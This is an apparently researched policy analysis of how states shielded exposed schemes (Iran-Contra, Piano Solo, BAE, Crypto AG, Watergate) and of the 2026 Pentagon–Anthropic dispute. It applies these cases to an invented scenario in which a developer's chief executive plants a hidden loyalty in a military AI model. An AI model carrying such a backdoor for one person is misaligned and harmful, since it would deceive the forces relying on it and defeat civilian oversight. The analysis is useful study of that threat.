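The Act worked better when the administration cooperated. North had sent the court a vague 265-page description of the secrets he planned to reveal, and after more inadequate notices Gesell limited him to 300 classified documents. Prosecutors and the agencies also agreed on a 42-page admission of facts to use instead of other secret papers. North got no more charges dropped this way, and in May 1989 a jury convicted him on three of the remaining 12. An appeals court later overturned those convictions because his televised testimony to Congress about the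 affair, given under immunity, might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

### How the Fernandez case collapsed

Joseph Fernandez was the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica, where he helped North supply the contras. Walsh charged him with lying to investigators about this work, including by describing a secret airstrip as a Costa Rican project. To avoid the problems of the North case, Walsh did not charge him with conspiracy.

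Fernandez said he needed to describe three other secret projects to show that Costa Rica feared an invasion by Nicaragua, which would make his story about the airstrip more believable. He also wanted to identify three CIA stations or other facilities to show that his superiors had known about the supply operation. Judge Claude Hilton agreed that both kinds of information were relevant and rejected a series of substitutes, including a key card that would have told jurors where the facilities were while witnesses referred to them by number.

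On November 22, 1989, Thornburgh became the first attorney general to file an affidavit blocking disclosure under this part of the Act. Hilton dismissed the case two days later, and an appeals court upheld his decision the following September.

Thornburgh could reasonably object to officially acknowledging the locations, on much the same grounds the Supreme Court later accepted in *Zubaydah*. Walsh accepted that the three projects needed protection and was willing to drop the related charges. By his account, he then needed only the locations of two well-known stations, one of which had appeared in a former chief's obituary. But Hilton had refused to narrow the case, so disclosing the locations might not have saved it.

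In October 1990, a Justice Department official explained the decision to Congress partly by calling the prosecution "a relatively weak one", according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Joseph F. Fernandez*. That reason is harder to defend, because Congress had created independent counsels so that the attorney general wouldn't make that judgement when the administration's own officials were suspects. Fernandez told a newspaper after the dismissal that he would have incriminated senior officials if the case had gone to trial.

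In the Office of Independent Counsel's *Concluding Observations*, Walsh wrote that no law set a standard for the attorney general's decision about the affidavit and no court could review it. He also wrote that an attorney general who advises the president has a conflict of interest when the president's officials are under investigation. He noted that administrations had made the same procedure work when they wanted to, as in the trial of the former Panamanian dictator Manuel Noriega. Walsh was hardly neutral, since he was writing about his own cases, but his legal point about the affidavit agrees with the text of the Act.

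Nobody could appoint an independent counsel like Walsh today, because Congress let the independent counsel law expire in 1999. The attorney general now appoints special counsels under Justice Department rules and can overrule or dismiss them. In the invented case, the attorney general would therefore supervise the prosecutor asking for the secrets and also decide whether to release them.

### The pardons of 1992

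Walsh's last big case was against Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary. Prosecutors said he had lied to investigators and concealed his notes about the affair. President George H. W. Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president and had just lost re-election, pardoned Weinberger and five others on December 24, 1992, twelve days before Weinberger's trial was due to start.

In the White House's *Grant of Executive Clemency* (1992), Bush wrote that the men had acted out of patriotism and hadn't sought to profit. He called the prosecutions "the criminalization of policy differences" and pointed out that several bodies had already investigated the affair thoroughly. The argument has some force because the officials had been carrying out a president's foreign policy, which the chief executive in the invented case couldn't claim.

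Bush also had an interest in the outcome, because Weinberger's notes referred to what Bush had known about the arms sales. Walsh wrote that no president had previously pardoned someone in whose trial he might have been a witness, according to WJCT's *George H.W. Bush’s Mixed Legacy In A Reagan-Era Scandal*. Yet Walsh concluded in his final report that neither Reagan nor Bush had broken any criminal law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Ties Reagan, Bush to Iran-Contra Cover-Up* (1994).

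Walsh charged 14 people in all. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions* lists 11 convictions, two of which appeals courts overturned. Bush pardoned two of the other three defendants before trial, and the third was Fernandez. Only Thomas Clines, a businessman convicted of tax offences, served a prison sentence.

A president can pardon someone before prosecutors bring charges, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon after Watergate. A president can also pardon a company. In March 2025, President Trump pardoned the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, which a judge had fined $100 million two months earlier. But a pardon covers only past federal crimes. If the secret loyalty stayed in the military model and the chief executive later used it, he could face new charges. A pardon also wouldn't stop state charges or lawsuits by investors.

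### A president's power over prosecutors and commissioners

The president might tell the attorney general to drop the case. *Trump v. United States* dealt with similar conversations. According to the indictment, after the 2020 election Trump pressed Justice Department officials to support false claims of fraud and threatened to replace the acting attorney general, who resisted. The Supreme Court ruled that Trump was absolutely immune from prosecution over these discussions, even though prosecutors had described the proposed investigations as shams. A president may discuss investigations with the attorney general, and courts can't examine a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official or private.

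A president who told the attorney general to leave the developer alone would therefore be safe from prosecution for that conversation, even if friendship was the only reason. But the immunity protects only the president, not the developer's chief executive, and the ruling doesn't require a judge to dismiss a case that prosecutors have already filed. For official acts outside a president's exclusive powers, the immunity is at least presumptive, so prosecutors might be able to overcome it. Private acts have no immunity, so if the president had joined the power grab, a court would have to decide which of the president's acts were official.

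Presidents used to have somewhat less control over independent agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating AI developers in 2026, can sue companies that deceive consumers. Since 1935 the Supreme Court had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without good cause. On June 29, 2026, the Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), expects the ruling to apply to dozens of similar agencies. The main exception is the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a separate decision the same day.

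Agencies like the FTC can't bring criminal charges, but they can collect evidence and impose civil penalties. After *Slaughter*, a president could dismiss FTC commissioners for pursuing the developer. The Court didn't decide whether a president can directly remove lower-ranking officers appointed by agency heads, and its reasoning has raised doubts about the job protections of ordinary civil servants. Congress could require at least one minority-party commissioner to agree before an agency acts. That would stop the president's party from using the agency on its own, but it wouldn't force an agency to open a case.

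### Do companies with political friends get off lightly?

Several studies have looked for favouritism in ordinary corporate cases. Most of them find some, but they disagree about where it enters.

Two studies of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, reach nearly opposite conclusions. *Partisan bias in securities enforcement*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, uses changes of president to examine how the agency treats companies when their party gains or loses control. Career staff can open investigations without asking political appointees, and the change from Bush to Obama had little or no effect on which companies they investigated. The study found signs of substantial bias at the enforcement stage, mainly after the change from Obama to Trump.

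Pandey, Shen and Wu, in *Partisan Regulatory Actions*, found bias in the investigations instead. They compared chief executives' political donations with the party that held most seats on the SEC. Companies whose chief executives favored the other party were 0.8 to 1 percentage point more likely to be investigated, and Simon Business School describes the upper figure as a 16% increase over the average firm. Political alignment had no effect on whether the SEC later published an enforcement release about the company's accounts. If they are right, career investigators may be less neutral than the other study suggests.

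Environmental cases suggest that political allies help companies most after an investigation. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* uses close elections, in which luck largely decides which companies end up with an ally in office, so the effect of the connection is easier to separate from other differences between companies. Connected and unconnected companies had similar emissions and faced similar numbers of investigations, but connected ones received less enforcement and lower penalties.

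Wu and Yan (2026), in *Does Political Connection Mitigate the Sanctions for Corruptions?*, studied 151 cases from 1995 to 2020 in which the government had caught companies bribing foreign officials (University of Waterloo, *Politically connected firms face softer penalties for bribery*). Companies that spent more on lobbying and campaign donations paid smaller fines relative to what they had gained from the bribes, especially when the bribes were larger. The government was also less likely to name the prosecutors in these companies' cases. Wu and Yan found no sign that the connected companies had cooperated more, but those companies might have had better lawyers.

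Evidence about the current administration is less rigorous. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, examined companies whose cases the Trump administration had dropped or halted. It found that 31 had donated to the president's inauguration or the new White House ballroom, and 12 had hired lobbyists close to the administration. Many large companies donate to whoever is in power, so these numbers alone can't show that the money bought leniency. Some of the slowdown in enforcement may also have other causes. The law firm A&O Shearman's *U.S. enforcement trends* (2026) attributes it to staff cuts as well as political priorities, and corporate prosecutions had already reached a record low in President Biden's last year.

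All these studies concern ordinary misconduct, where leniency might mean a smaller fine. An official willing to reduce a fine might still refuse to protect someone who had tried to take control of the army's AI. The studies also measure donations, lobbying and party loyalty, not how much the government depends on a company's products. They give good reason to expect a lenient settlement for a well-connected developer, but weak evidence that officials would let its chief executive escape punishment entirely.

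### How long could officials hold a case back?

Once prosecutors have filed charges, they need a judge's permission to drop them, but a judge can't force them to prosecute. In February 2025 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, partly on the grounds that the case was distracting him from helping with immigration enforcement. At least seven prosecutors resigned, including the acting head of the Manhattan office, Danielle Sassoon, whose letter of protest became public. In April Judge Dale Ho recognised that he couldn't make the department pursue the case, and he dismissed the charges permanently so that the administration couldn't threaten to revive them if Adams displeased it.

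Resignations in the invented case would similarly alert the public that something was wrong. They might also make an attorney general hesitate, since somebody has to sign the court papers. But prosecutors who resigned would still have to protect any secrets they had learned, so a public letter might leave out the facts that made them quit.

Anyone who wants a trial has a better chance of getting one by waiting for a new president. A later administration can reopen an investigation that its predecessor closed, and companies know this. In February, *Corporate America’s Trump bet at risk as Democrats threaten probes* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that Democrats were already threatening to investigate companies that had sided with Trump. A later administration could also release secrets an earlier attorney general withheld, but that wouldn't revive charges a judge had permanently dismissed.

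The delay can still prevent a prosecution. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, so a president who served two terms could outlast the deadline for something that happened early in the first. For a conspiracy, the five years generally start with the last act that furthered it, and prosecutors could argue that each update that preserved the secret loyalty was such an act. Evidence also gets harder to use as it ages. Walsh (1992) complained in *Text of Walsh Response to Bush Pardon* that investigators received Weinberger's notes only after deadlines had passed and key witnesses said they had forgotten what happened. A new attorney general with the power to prosecute might have too little evidence if the developer's computing logs had been erased by then.

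## What happened when earlier exposed schemes had state protection?

Officials who want to protect someone can classify the records, contest the lawsuits and neglect the prosecution at the same time. Outsiders may still get a remedy if they have enough power or evidence of their own. In five earlier episodes, people found out about a scheme that some part of a state wanted to protect. One ended with a president resigning. In another, the full papers took 23 years to come out, and nobody went to prison for what the papers described.

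### An Italian plan to occupy the cities

In June 1964 Italy's first full coalition of Christian Democrats and Socialists fell after less than seven months. President Antonio Segni didn't want another, because he thought it would eventually bring the Communists to power. General Giovanni De Lorenzo commanded the Carabinieri, a police force with military status. His staff prepared a plan for the unrest that a more conservative government might provoke. They called it Piano Solo, because the Carabinieri would act alone.

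*Piano Solo, quando si cominciò a perdere il senso dello Stato* (Pagano, 2021) describes the plan, under which the Carabinieri would take control of Milan, Genoa and Turin, occupy key points in Rome, and intern 731 "subversives" at a base in Sardinia. Their targets in Milan included the offices of the Socialist Party, which had just been in government.

The Carabinieri never carried out the plan, but it may have affected the coalition talks. Giannantoni recounts in *Il "Piano Solo" fu deciso dal Quirinale prigioniero dei fantasmi anti-comunisti* that De Lorenzo met Prime Minister Aldo Moro and other Christian Democrat leaders in a colleague's living room on July 16 and gave them his gloomy view of the country's mood. Early on July 18 the parties agreed on a new coalition with a milder programme.

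On May 14, 1967, the magazine *L'Espresso* reported that Segni and De Lorenzo had been preparing a coup. De Lorenzo accused two of its journalists, Eugenio Scalfari and Lino Jannuzzi, of criminal defamation. The journalists needed the official inquiries into his conduct to defend themselves, but the government had deleted passages on security grounds. *Tutta la trama parola per parola* (Cipriani, 1991) says that a four-page report by General Giorgio Manes, deputy commander of the Carabinieri, had 72 deletions. A former intelligence official said that Francesco Cossiga, then a junior defence minister, had proposed the deletions and that the prime minister's office had approved them.

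The prosecutor, Vittorio Occorsio, asked the court to acquit the journalists anyway. He admitted that he had begun the trial thinking their allegations were fairy tales, but by February 1968 he believed the evidence had proved that Carabinieri commanders met, handed out lists of names and planned to arrest the people on them. *Il processo ha provato la verità sui piani illegali del luglio 1964* (1968) reported his speech in l'Unità. The Communist Party, a target of the plan, owned that newspaper, but Occorsio was hardly a natural ally of the defendants.

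On March 1 the judges convicted both journalists. They rejected the story of a coup and also Scalfari's much milder claim that De Lorenzo had ordered emergency measures beyond his powers. But according to Cipriani, a commission of three generals that the government had appointed that January found that De Lorenzo had taken illegal steps towards occupying the main cities. Scalfari and Jannuzzi stayed out of prison because they won seats in parliament that spring, which gave them immunity.

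Moro's government also opposed a parliamentary inquiry. Parliament eventually held one, but the inquiry never received the full texts. Manes came to testify in June 1969 and died of a heart attack before he could begin. The complete papers reached Parliament on December 28, 1990, according to *Relazione semestrale sullo stato dei lavori* by Gualtieri (1991), who chaired a later commission on terrorism. The list of people to arrest wasn't among them, and nobody has found it since.

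Italians still disagree about how dangerous the plan was. l'Unità's *È l'ora X, occupate tutte le città* (1991) called it a detailed plan for a military coup by 20,000 men. In *Il Piano Solo e la teoria del golpe negli anni Sessanta* (2000), the members of parliament Manca, Mantica and Fragalà described it as only three rough drafts, one typed, one in pen and one in pencil. They relied heavily on the 1968 judgment, which is weak evidence because the judges hadn't seen the deleted passages. They also relied on Cossiga's sworn statement that there were no lists with the plan when he collected it, but Cossiga had reportedly proposed the deletions.

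Pagano explains that most historians take a position in between. They think Segni used the plan as a threat to push the government to the right but never attempted a coup. Even the threat is hard to prove. The Socialist leader, Pietro Nenni, wrote in his diary during the talks that nobody knew what might happen without a quick agreement. But in 1967 he wrote that nobody had threatened his party with a coup. *L'Espresso* therefore probably exaggerated, and the deletions made it harder both to correct the exaggeration and to prove the rest of the story.

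Moro, who had been responsible for the deletions as prime minister, defended the secrecy in February 1978. He told Scalfari that he was sorry, but that he had been forced to choose between a defendant's rights and the security of the state. A month later the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, kidnapped him. Before they killed him, he confirmed an important part of the story, writing that Segni had used the military preparations to block or restrain the coalition's policies.

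In Giannantoni's view, the secrecy mainly protected the presidency, and General De Lorenzo became the scapegoat. He had already lost his post as head of the army in April 1967, after a separate scandal over 157,000 files that military intelligence kept on Italians. He then entered parliament.

Defenders of Segni have also attacked the source of the story. Manca and colleagues cite a former officer of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, who claimed to have supplied the magazine's dossier. Jannuzzi later blamed the talk of a coup on KGB manipulation, although a historian sympathetic to Segni found his account unreliable. In the invented case, officials could likewise suggest that foreign spies leaked the developer's logs. That might be true, but the logs could still be genuine.

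### The oil cartel and the grand jury

The American government once replaced a criminal case against the country's largest oil companies with a civil one on national security grounds. In 1952, staff of the Federal Trade Commission described how seven companies, five of them American, had divided up foreign markets and controlled prices. The government first kept their report secret, but a Senate committee published it that August with some passages removed. By then President Harry Truman had ordered a criminal investigation, and prosecutors asked a grand jury to demand records from the companies.

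The British government owned most of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, and told it not to give its documents to American investigators. In December 1952 an American judge excused the company from producing them, ruling that it was effectively part of a foreign government.

The State, Defense and Interior departments also opposed the case. They argued that calling the companies criminals would help Soviet propaganda and endanger oil supplies from the Middle East. Iran had nationalised Anglo-Iranian's operations in 1951, and US officials hoped American companies would help restart Iran's exports. Justice Department lawyers replied that the cartel itself was bad for national security.

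In January 1953, days before leaving office, Truman told the attorney general to drop the grand jury investigation and sue the companies instead, provided they agreed to produce their records. Leonard Emmerglick, who worked on the case, told a Senate subcommittee in 1974 that Truman had decided this reluctantly. He said General Omar Bradley, the country's most senior military officer, had assured the president that national security required it.

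The new administration sued the five American companies in April 1953. But it also asked them to join a consortium that would run Iran's oil industry, and the attorney general advised that joining wouldn't break competition law. After that, the government could hardly argue in court that the same companies mustn't produce oil together. Three of them accepted court-approved settlements between 1960 and 1963, the government dropped its case against the other two in 1968, and no executive stood trial.

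Officials had good reason to worry about Iran, so their security argument was probably sincere. Truman also preserved part of the case by choosing a civil suit. But the government made itself more dependent on the companies while it was suing them, which weakened its case. The Pentagon could create a similar problem in the invented scenario by giving the developer more classified work during an investigation.

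### The Saudi threat to Britain

American officials in the oil case worried about how other countries might react, while in a British case another government made an explicit threat. The arms manufacturer BAE Systems was the main contractor for Al-Yamamah, a series of deals that began in 1985, in which Britain supplied Saudi Arabia with aircraft and took payment in oil. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which handles Britain's largest fraud and corruption cases, opened an investigation in 2004 after press reports of secret payments to Saudi officials.

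BAE was the first to object on public-interest grounds. In November 2005 its lawyers warned the attorney general that the investigation could damage relations with Saudi Arabia and cost Britain a large order for Typhoon fighter jets. The Serious Fraud Office considered the warning, consulted ministers and continued the investigation. In 2006, as investigators were about to examine Swiss bank accounts, Saudi officials threatened to end both the aircraft negotiations and their cooperation against terrorism.

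Prime Minister Tony Blair urged the attorney general to consider the harm to national security. Britain's ambassador to Saudi Arabia told Robert Wardle, the director of the Serious Fraud Office, that British lives were at risk. Wardle stopped the investigation on December 14, 2006. In September 2007, Saudi Arabia ordered 72 Typhoon fighter jets.

Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and the Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged Wardle's decision. The High Court ruled in their favour in April 2008 because he had given in to a threat without showing that there was no other way to deal with it. The judges noted that anyone subject to English criminal law who made such a threat would have risked prosecution for trying to pervert the course of justice.

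The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed that ruling on July 30, 2008. The law lords considered whether Wardle had been entitled to make the decision, not whether they agreed with it. He had resisted pressure for months and stopped the investigation only after experts told him that lives were in danger. Lord Bingham doubted that a responsible official could have decided otherwise. An international treaty against bribery forbids prosecutors from considering relations with another country, but the court didn't settle how that rule applies to threats to national security. Wardle had said he would have made the same choice even if it broke the treaty.

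The ruling would be a worrying precedent if a developer's chief executive could use it too. If he threatened to shut down a model that soldiers needed, a prosecutor who gave in could cite the danger to them, much as Wardle cited terrorism. But the government can arrest a chief executive, seize company property or order the service to continue, and Britain could do none of these things to the Saudi government. A court might therefore ask much harder questions about why the prosecutor had no alternative.

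BAE still paid a penalty because it also did business with the United States. The Justice Department began its own investigation in 2007. In March 2010 BAE pleaded guilty to breaking arms-export rules and to conspiring to defraud the United States, partly by making false statements about its safeguards against bribery. It was fined $400 million. The conspiracy charge relied on the same law Walsh had tried to use against Oliver North in the Iran-Contra affair.

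BAE didn't admit bribery, and no executive went to prison over the Saudi deals. American prosecutors told the judge that the charge they had chosen was unlikely to trigger European rules requiring governments to exclude BAE from public contracts. Britain reached its own £30 million settlement with BAE over a radar sale to Tanzania, but never reopened the Saudi investigation. The Americans prosecuted BAE despite its protection in Britain, but they too were careful to let it stay in business.

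### A company that intelligence agencies owned

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it in 1970 and had many of its machines built with weaknesses that let the agencies read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in 1993, and the CIA remained the owner until about 2018. This is the closest of the five cases to a secret loyalty, because customers relied on a product that secretly served somebody else.

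Even most of the company's staff didn't know about the scheme. In 1977 the company fired Peter Frutiger, an engineer who had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The NSA had complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages. An AI developer's engineers might similarly mistake a secret loyalty for an ordinary fault and repair it. The people behind the loyalty would then have to partly reveal themselves to restore it.

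In March 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. He knew nothing about the company's owners. The company paid for his release and then dismissed him. He then told journalists about his suspicions, and former employees supported him. Swiss police investigated but said they couldn't confirm the allegations. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* published a detailed account of the NSA's links with the company, but the company continued to deny them and to sell its machines.

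The proof came in February 2020, when the *Washington Post* and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on a leaked CIA history of the operation. That November, a Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services reported that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and had later used the weaknesses itself. The service had kept this from its ministers until late 2019. The committee thought Swiss law had allowed the cooperation, but held the government politically responsible for failing to supervise the service.

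By then, little was left to stop, because the owners had broken up the company in 2018 and sold its parts. Swiss prosecutors opened a criminal case over its export licences and closed it in December 2020. For most of the operation, officials only had to keep quiet while the company denied everything. They hadn't needed to defend the operation in court or claim a privilege.

Crypto AG carried out its owners' orders, whereas the chief executive in the invented case would be deceiving the army he supplied. Crypto AG's customers were foreign governments, which couldn't investigate a company in Switzerland, but the American military could examine a model on its own network. Still, Crypto AG's history shows that a hidden weakness can survive years of public suspicion when nobody has a document that proves it.

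### Nixon's attempt to use the CIA

On June 17, 1972, police arrested five men who had broken into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. One was Bernard Barker, who had also taken part in the Fielding burglary. FBI agents traced money from his bank account to President Nixon's re-election campaign, partly through a bank in Mexico.

On June 23 H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, proposed having the CIA tell the FBI to stay out of the matter, and Nixon agreed. The pretext was that further investigation might expose secret CIA operations. That afternoon Haldeman and John Ehrlichman gave the instruction to the CIA's two top officials. The deputy director, Vernon Walters, passed the warning to L. Patrick Gray, the FBI's acting director, and Gray delayed interviews with two men connected to the money.

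The attempt worked for less than two weeks. Walters checked and found no CIA operation in Mexico that the FBI might expose. He also refused White House lawyer John Dean's request that the CIA pay the burglars' bail and salaries. Gray's agents wanted to continue, so Gray insisted on a written request from the CIA. On July 6 Walters told Gray there was no security reason to hold back, and the FBI went ahead with the interviews.

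Both men helped the White House at times. Walters delivered the false warning before he checked it. Gray later gave Dean FBI files and destroyed papers from the safe of Howard Hunt, who had helped organise both burglaries. But neither wanted his agency to take the blame for a political crime, and the demand for a written request meant somebody at the CIA would have had to sign a false statement.

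Nixon might have survived even after the FBI resumed its work. Mark Felt, the bureau's second-in-command, secretly helped the *Washington Post*, and a Senate committee began an investigation in early 1973. That July a former White House aide revealed that Nixon had recorded his own conversations. In October Nixon ordered the firing of the special prosecutor who wanted the tapes, but the public reaction forced him to accept another.

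The Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over the recordings on July 24, 1974. It noted that he hadn't claimed they contained military or diplomatic secrets, and that judges would owe such a claim far more deference. On August 5 he released the recording from June 23, 1972, which proved that he had approved the plan to use the CIA. He lost most of his remaining support in Congress and resigned four days later. Juries convicted several of his closest aides, but President Ford pardoned Nixon.

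### Comparing the five cases

The cases began in different ways, so the times below are only roughly comparable.

| Case | What came out | Who invoked security | What they blocked | What remedy came | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piano Solo | A plan to occupy cities and intern opponents | Moro's government | Evidence for the journalists and Parliament | Release of the papers, but no convictions over the plan | 23 years from the magazine story |
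| Oil cartel | Agreements on foreign markets and prices | The State, Defense and Interior departments | The criminal investigation | Civil settlements with three companies | 8 years to the first settlement, 16 to the end |
| BAE | Suspected bribes to Saudi officials | Blair, after Saudi threats | The British investigation | An American guilty plea and fine | About 6 years from the opening of the British inquiry |
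| Crypto AG | Rigged encryption machines | Intelligence agencies, by keeping the ownership secret | Discovery by customers and Swiss ministers | A parliamentary report after the company had closed | About 26 years from Bühler's public allegations |
| Watergate | A burglary linked to the president's campaign | Nixon's aides, through the CIA | Two FBI interviews, briefly | Nixon's resignation and convictions of his aides | 26 months from the burglary |

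Five cases are far too few to show how often protection succeeds. They also can't include schemes that officials concealed completely, which probably makes protection look weaker than it is. But the table also leaves out scandals in which officials could have protected someone and didn't, and including them would make protection look less common.

Only Piano Solo and Watergate concerned political power at home, and in both, the president was among the suspects. None of the cases involved AI, or a private company trying to take over its own country. Adding Iran-Contra or the immunity Congress gave the telephone companies wouldn't change that. The five cases are more useful for showing how protection fails than for estimating how likely it is to work.

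### Why rival institutions needed documents

Watergate had the fastest serious remedy and the most institutions able to act. The FBI could investigate without the CIA's permission, the other party controlled Congress, and the courts could order the president to produce evidence. If one institution had given up, another might have continued.

Rivals alone weren't enough in Italy, though. A prosecutor supported the journalists, a general wrote a critical report, and Parliament held an inquiry, but all of them depended on documents the government controlled. The Socialists, who had the most reason to be angry about the plan, were back in the coalition and had little interest in bringing it down. In the oil case, the Justice Department openly disagreed with the State and Defense departments, but all three answered to Truman, who could end the argument.

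The documents' contents also mattered. The recording of June 23 showed why the White House had asked the CIA to intervene, so Nixon could no longer claim that he had honestly feared for secret operations. The Italian papers showed what the Carabinieri had planned, but not whether Moro kept them secret to protect the country or its president. To show that officials in the invented case were abusing secrecy, investigators would need messages among those officials.

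Investigators were lucky to have Nixon's tapes, since few people record themselves committing a crime. The tapes were useful only because an aide revealed that they existed and the courts made Nixon hand them over. An AI developer's records would not help investigators if its chief executive could delete them before a judge heard of them.

### What foreign authorities could and couldn't do

BAE is the clearest case of a foreign authority providing a remedy that the company's own government had blocked. Saudi Arabia's threat to Britain didn't give British ministers power over American prosecutors. BAE also had a large business in the United States and had made promises to the American government, which gave those prosecutors grounds for a charge and some leverage.

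But in the oil case, a foreign government helped protect one of the companies by keeping the company's documents out of an American investigation. In the Crypto AG case, Switzerland had authority over the company, but Swiss intelligence had begun to benefit from the scheme. A foreign investigation is therefore most useful when the foreign state has power over the company and nothing to gain from its misconduct. A country whose army used the developer's model might meet the first condition but not the second.

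### How dependence affected the punishment

Governments were most lenient with the companies they needed most. American officials wanted the oil companies to operate in Iran, so they accepted promises instead of pursuing criminal trials. Britain was lenient with BAE because it wanted Saudi intelligence and aircraft orders, and even American prosecutors avoided a charge that might have shut the company out of European contracts. At the peak of the Crypto AG operation, at least 40% of the foreign messages that the NSA decoded by machine came from the company's devices, which gave its owners a strong reason to keep the operation running.

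By contrast, the Watergate burglars had nothing the country needed. Nixon was harder to replace, but under the Constitution his vice president could take over the same day. The Italian army could replace De Lorenzo too. The Christian Democrats had more to lose if the scandal reached Segni, a member of their party, which might explain why De Lorenzo lost his post while the papers stayed secret.

The pattern fits the invented case only in part. The oil companies' price agreement and the bribes to Saudi officials didn't threaten the government's control of its own army, so officials who wanted lenient treatment could tolerate them. A military model loyal to someone else would threaten that control, so officials who needed the developer would have to find a way to keep its model while removing the loyalty.

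That might mean forcing out the chief executive, retraining the model under military supervision and keeping the investigation secret. It would stop the immediate danger if the retraining worked, and officials could honestly call it a remedy. But if some of them had known about the order, it would protect them roughly as Moro's government protected Segni, by removing a scapegoat from office and keeping the papers secret.

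## Does the government's conduct in 2026 show that it would act against an AI developer?

None of those earlier schemes involved an AI developer. But in 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic out of all federal business while the military was still using its model in a war. That attempt is the strongest evidence against the idea that being useful protects a developer from the government.

### The terms that Anthropic refused

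Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects, and it recorded no supply-chain risk from the company until March 2026. When the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

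Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run such weapons and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Defence officials worried that they might need a company's permission during an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that he would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

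### What the government did in February and March

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

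At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help during the changeover. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this wider ban.

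Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated Monday, March 2. The next day, Hegseth signed the designation under a 2010 law that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from its national-security systems and under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lawfare identified only one earlier public use of either law, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. No American company was previously known to have received such a designation.

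But the negotiations were still going on. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in the California case. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. The court saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and didn't want judges to manage the military's AI supply during a war.

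### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. The rulings differ partly because the two laws are worded differently. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin thought this meant covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

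The 2018 law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" neutrally. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's later petition quotes his definition as "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates Claude. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but he thought the law was concerned only with what a supplier does to its product.

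The judges also considered different stages in a model's life. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't see or change a model once it is on a military network, and that its usage policy there is only a contractual promise. Katsas considered training, when the company could teach a model to refuse whatever the contract prohibited. A "critical defense system" might then "fail to engage", in words quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both could be right, because a company that can't control a deployed model can still shape its replacement.

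The courts disagreed about free speech for reasons that the wording of the laws doesn't explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael's memo said the company had become a greater risk partly because it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because Michael was still trying to make a deal and the government later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work. The D.C. Circuit majority instead concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

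The Pentagon clearly cared about that term, which it had demanded for months. But a company that refuses a customer's terms normally just loses the contract, so Lin's explanation better accounts for the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. The D.C. Circuit considered a narrower measure, the exclusion from defence work under the 2018 law, which was easier to defend.

The courts also disagreed about whether the government had to warn the company first. Lin found no emergency that justified acting without notice, and she relied on a ruling the D.C. Circuit itself had made nine days earlier in a case about the company Hesai. The majority in Anthropic's case thought prompt notice afterwards, with a chance to respond, was enough.

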